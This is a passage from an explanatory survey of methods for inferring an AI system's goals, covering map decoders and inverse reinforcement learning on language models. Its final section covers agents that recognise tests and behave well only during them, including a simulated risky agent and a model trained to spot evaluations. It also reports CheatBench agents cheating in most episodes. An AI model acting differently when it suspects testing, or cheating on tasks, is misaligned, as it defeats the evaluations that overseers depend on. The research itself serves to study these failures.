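The researchers trained small neural networks to decode the model's beliefs about what was in each square of the grid from its internal activity. These decoders identified about 70% of squares correctly. Their predictions for walls were vague, but their top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were within two squares of the true positions on average.

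The decoded maps helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. If the model walks towards a square beside the goal because its internal map is blurred, it may still be trying to reach the goal. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because a position often has more than one optimal move. Across all moves, the real grid matched the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 83%).

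Another decoder tested for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves from its activity. It predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards. Using the activity before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves in 7% of cases. Guessing among four directions would get all five right only 0.1% of the time, so the activity contained some information about later moves.

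However, a decoder may find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activity in every layer, either at the words describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing it in a single layer, at the places the map decoders read from, had no effect.

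The internal evidence also concerned a goal that the researchers had given the model. It helped them tell whether the model was mistaken about the grid or failing to pursue that goal, but they didn't use it to discover an objective they hadn't specified.

### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Other researchers have applied IRL directly to language models, which developers often train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward that represents what people prefer. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such a reward from a model's output. They used a known reward to train several small models to avoid toxic language, so that they could check the recovered reward against it.

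The data for each model were 20,000 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one from before training and one from after. The goal was to find a reward function that scored the later response higher in each pair. Each response counts as a single choice, so there is no need to work out the consequences of moves. But many reward functions can still fit. If training also made the responses blander, for example, a reward for blandness might fit nearly as well as one for avoiding toxicity.

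Joselowitz and colleagues gave all pairs of responses the same weight. Patel and colleagues later gave extra weight to "failures", pairs that the current reward function got wrong or scored almost equally, and required a larger difference between their scores. They prove that the stricter requirements shrink the feasible set, but a smaller set is better only if it still contains the true reward. If two responses really are almost equally good, requiring a large difference between them excludes the true reward.

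The next table gives results for Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model. The first score measures how well the recovered reward classifies responses, and a perfect score is 1. The second measures how far the recovered reward is from the true one, ignoring differences in scale and any added constant, so lower is better. The max-margin method looks for a clear gap in each pair, and the max-entropy method assumes noisy choices.

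| Method | Classification score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, equal weights | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy, equal weights | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures found with true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Max-entropy, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Max-entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

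In Patel and colleagues' results, the versions without labels classify responses best but are furthest from the true reward. This contradicts their claim that these versions recover the reward most faithfully. The versions that get closer need true labels of which responses are toxic, which an observer of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

A recovered reward can still be a useful, if partial, substitute for the true reward in training. When the researchers retrained another small model, SmolLM2-360M, with a reward from their method, about 6% of its responses were toxic, compared with 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the true reward. This result doesn't show what the original model was pursuing. Even a perfect copy of the training reward wouldn't show that, because agents can learn a proxy for the reward that trained them.

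### Agents that notice tests

All these methods assume that an agent's behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. An agent that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that a finite series of tests can't identify such an agent's objective.

The argument starts with two possible agents. One follows the intended objective everywhere. The other follows it whenever it sees signs of a test, but pursues something else in situations the tests don't cover. In every test, both agents choose each action with the same probability, so they are equally likely to produce any given set of results. Repeating the tests therefore can't distinguish them, and neither can any method of analysing the results.

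The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from one assumption. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the candidates include two agents that behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, so the tests can't distinguish them. This would be true even if the agents didn't know anyone was testing them, just as records of A's games can't show what A would do in positions it never faces.

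An agent's awareness of being tested undermines the usual remedy, which is to test it on a random sample of realistic situations. If the agent can't tell tests from real use and passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from real situations, the observer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time in real use. This bound doesn't hold if the agent recognises tests, because it could pass all 1,000 and still fail every time in real use.

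Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can change. Let Z be everything the agent can observe, and let R be whether it is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

√(2 I(Z; R))

with information measured using natural logarithms. Suppose the only clue is a sign that correctly identifies tests and real use 55% of the time. The limit is then 10 percentage points. If the sign is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 86 points. Making tests harder to recognise is therefore worthwhile even if testers can't remove every clue.

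In a simulated example, agents had to cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half the layouts in real use did. An agent programmed to take a risky shortcut when guardrails were scarce failed 0.008% of the time in tests and 48% of the time in real use. A safe agent failed 0.009% of the time in tests, so the tests couldn't distinguish the two. This result depends on testers never varying the guardrails, the one clue the risky agent used. Removing them from a single layout would almost certainly have exposed that agent.

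Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described real use. The model was always right on new prompts that kept the original wording of these descriptions. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased the descriptions, it gave the right label only 16% of the time. Most responses contained neither label, and the model gave the label for real use only once in 2,880 attempts. So training can produce a model that behaves differently in tests, but this one responded to particular phrases rather than to the idea of being tested. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

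Recent models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and Phan and colleagues recorded when agents in CheatBench said that the task might be checking their honesty. Suspicion during tests doesn't by itself show that a model can recognise them, because the model might be equally suspicious in real use.

Agents that suspect a test don't always behave better. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 75% of the episodes in which they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62% of the others. Finding a planted opportunity gives an agent both a reason to be suspicious and a chance to cheat, so suspicion itself could still affect behaviour.

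A better test would change only whether the agent suspects it is being tested. Palisade Research plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions on a large scale, and to alter the internal activity of models whose parameters are public. If researchers could suppress a model's internal sign that it is in a test, they could compare its behaviour with and without suspicion in the same situation. They would also have to check that the model uses what they changed, because Arghal and colleagues could read a map from parts of a model's internal activity where altering a single layer had no effect.
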